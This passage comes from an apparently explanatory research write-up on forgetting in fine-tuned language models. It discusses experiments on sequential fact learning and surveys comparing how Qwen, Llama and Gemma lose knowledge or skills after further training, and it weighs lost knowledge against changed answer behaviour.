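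After researchers taught the model 20 facts in sequence, it correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 if they had taught each fact by repeating one statement, and 46% if they had used 24 varied examples per fact. In a further experiment, almost all of this difference came from how they taught the later facts. Switching those from repeated statements to varied examples raised accuracy on an earlier fact by 37.6 points, while changing how they taught the earlier fact had no clear effect. The repeated statements also changed the weights more, so the size of the updates may matter as well as the variety of the examples.

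There is some evidence of lost access. In 54 cases with repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact, even though a median of 69% of the increase that training had produced in the log-probability of the fact's statement remained. About 69% of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from a fact taught later, so newer facts seem to have displaced older ones that had left a trace in the weights.

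A model can retain a trace of a fact without being able to use it. If training had raised a statement's total log-probability by 20, losing 31% of that gain would make the statement about 500 times less probable than it was just after training. Training on many invented facts could also make any statement of that kind more probable, so a fair control would measure the probability of similar statements the model never learned. O'Neill and colleagues accept that their evidence is indirect and that they haven't shown the facts can be recovered.

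The training also lowered the model's accuracy on 100 general questions (40 from GSM8K, 40 from MMLU and 20 on following a format) from 81.0% to 62.3%. This happened even with varied training examples, the method that preserved more facts. The fall is about three standard errors, so it is probably not noise, but it may not all be lost knowledge. The 20 format questions could account for the entire fall if the model now failed nearly all of them, and the combined score doesn't show whether it did.

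Putting a fact in the prompt helps separate the two kinds of damage, because the model then has to use the fact but doesn't have to remember it. All three rows below show results for strictly correct answers to questions that require applying a fact or combining it with other knowledge.

| Model and source of the fact | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original model, new fact in the prompt | 83.3% |
| After 20 facts, new fact in the prompt | 73.9% |
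| After 20 facts, earlier fact only in the weights | 45.6% |

The first gap, 9.4 points, measures how much worse the model has become at using a fact in its context. This is weak evidence of general damage, since there were only 60 such questions. The second gap, 28.3 points, comes from having to recall facts from the weights. It includes facts the model can't retrieve, facts that later training eroded, and any it never learned properly. The two rows also use different facts, so this gap is only approximate. Still, most of the shortfall seems to involve storing or retrieving facts, and a smaller part weaker reasoning.

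### Which losses look real?

The best evidence of lost knowledge in these surveys comes from Qwen2.5-Math. The table uses Harmon and colleagues' detailed results to compare several models' accuracy, after removing lucky guesses, on MMLU subjects such as history, law and psychology.

| Model | Prompt | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | Examples, no reasoning | 74.2% |
| After continued pretraining on maths | Examples, no reasoning | 49.5% |
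| After maths pretraining, then R1 reasoning training | Reasoning, no examples | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after instruction tuning, no maths stage | Reasoning, no examples | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | Examples, no reasoning | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after R1 reasoning training | Reasoning, no examples | 65.8% |

The first two models received the same kind of prompt, and both had to give a short answer without reasoning. Maths pretraining made 20.0% of answers newly wrong and only 1.6% newly right, an imbalance far too large to come from changed guesses. Further training and a different prompt recovered less than 7 of the 25 points lost. The reasoning training probably didn't keep the score low, because similar training barely changed Llama's score. The right retraining might still recover some of the knowledge, but a change of answer format is a poor explanation for the loss, because it persisted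 under both kinds of prompt.

Losses in maths and code in CapTrack are harder to interpret. They occurred in Llama and Gemma, whose replies became more than a third shorter, but not in Qwen, whose replies barely changed length. Llama also wrote 13.6% fewer reasoning steps. Shorter working could have caused much of the decline in maths, just as a poor reasoning style seems to have caused much of the decline in the experiments on training with another model's chat answers.

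The multilingual losses don't fit that explanation, because Qwen's scores fell while its replies stayed the same length, and Gemma's scores held up while its replies got shorter. The losses also fit poorly with the hypothesis that fine-tuning mainly biases a model towards tasks like its new data. If the legal data was mostly in English, we would expect smaller losses in other languages under that hypothesis. Llama, at least, has probably lost some multilingual ability, but before concluding this, an evaluator would have to check how many replies were correct but in the wrong language.

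For the other large losses, the surveys' prompts can't separate forgetting from changed behaviour. This applies to the code-trained models that did not answer with a letter, and to the losses in culture and knowledge after instruction tuning, where only the base models saw worked examples. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can count knowledge as forgotten when the model still has it but the test fails to bring it out.
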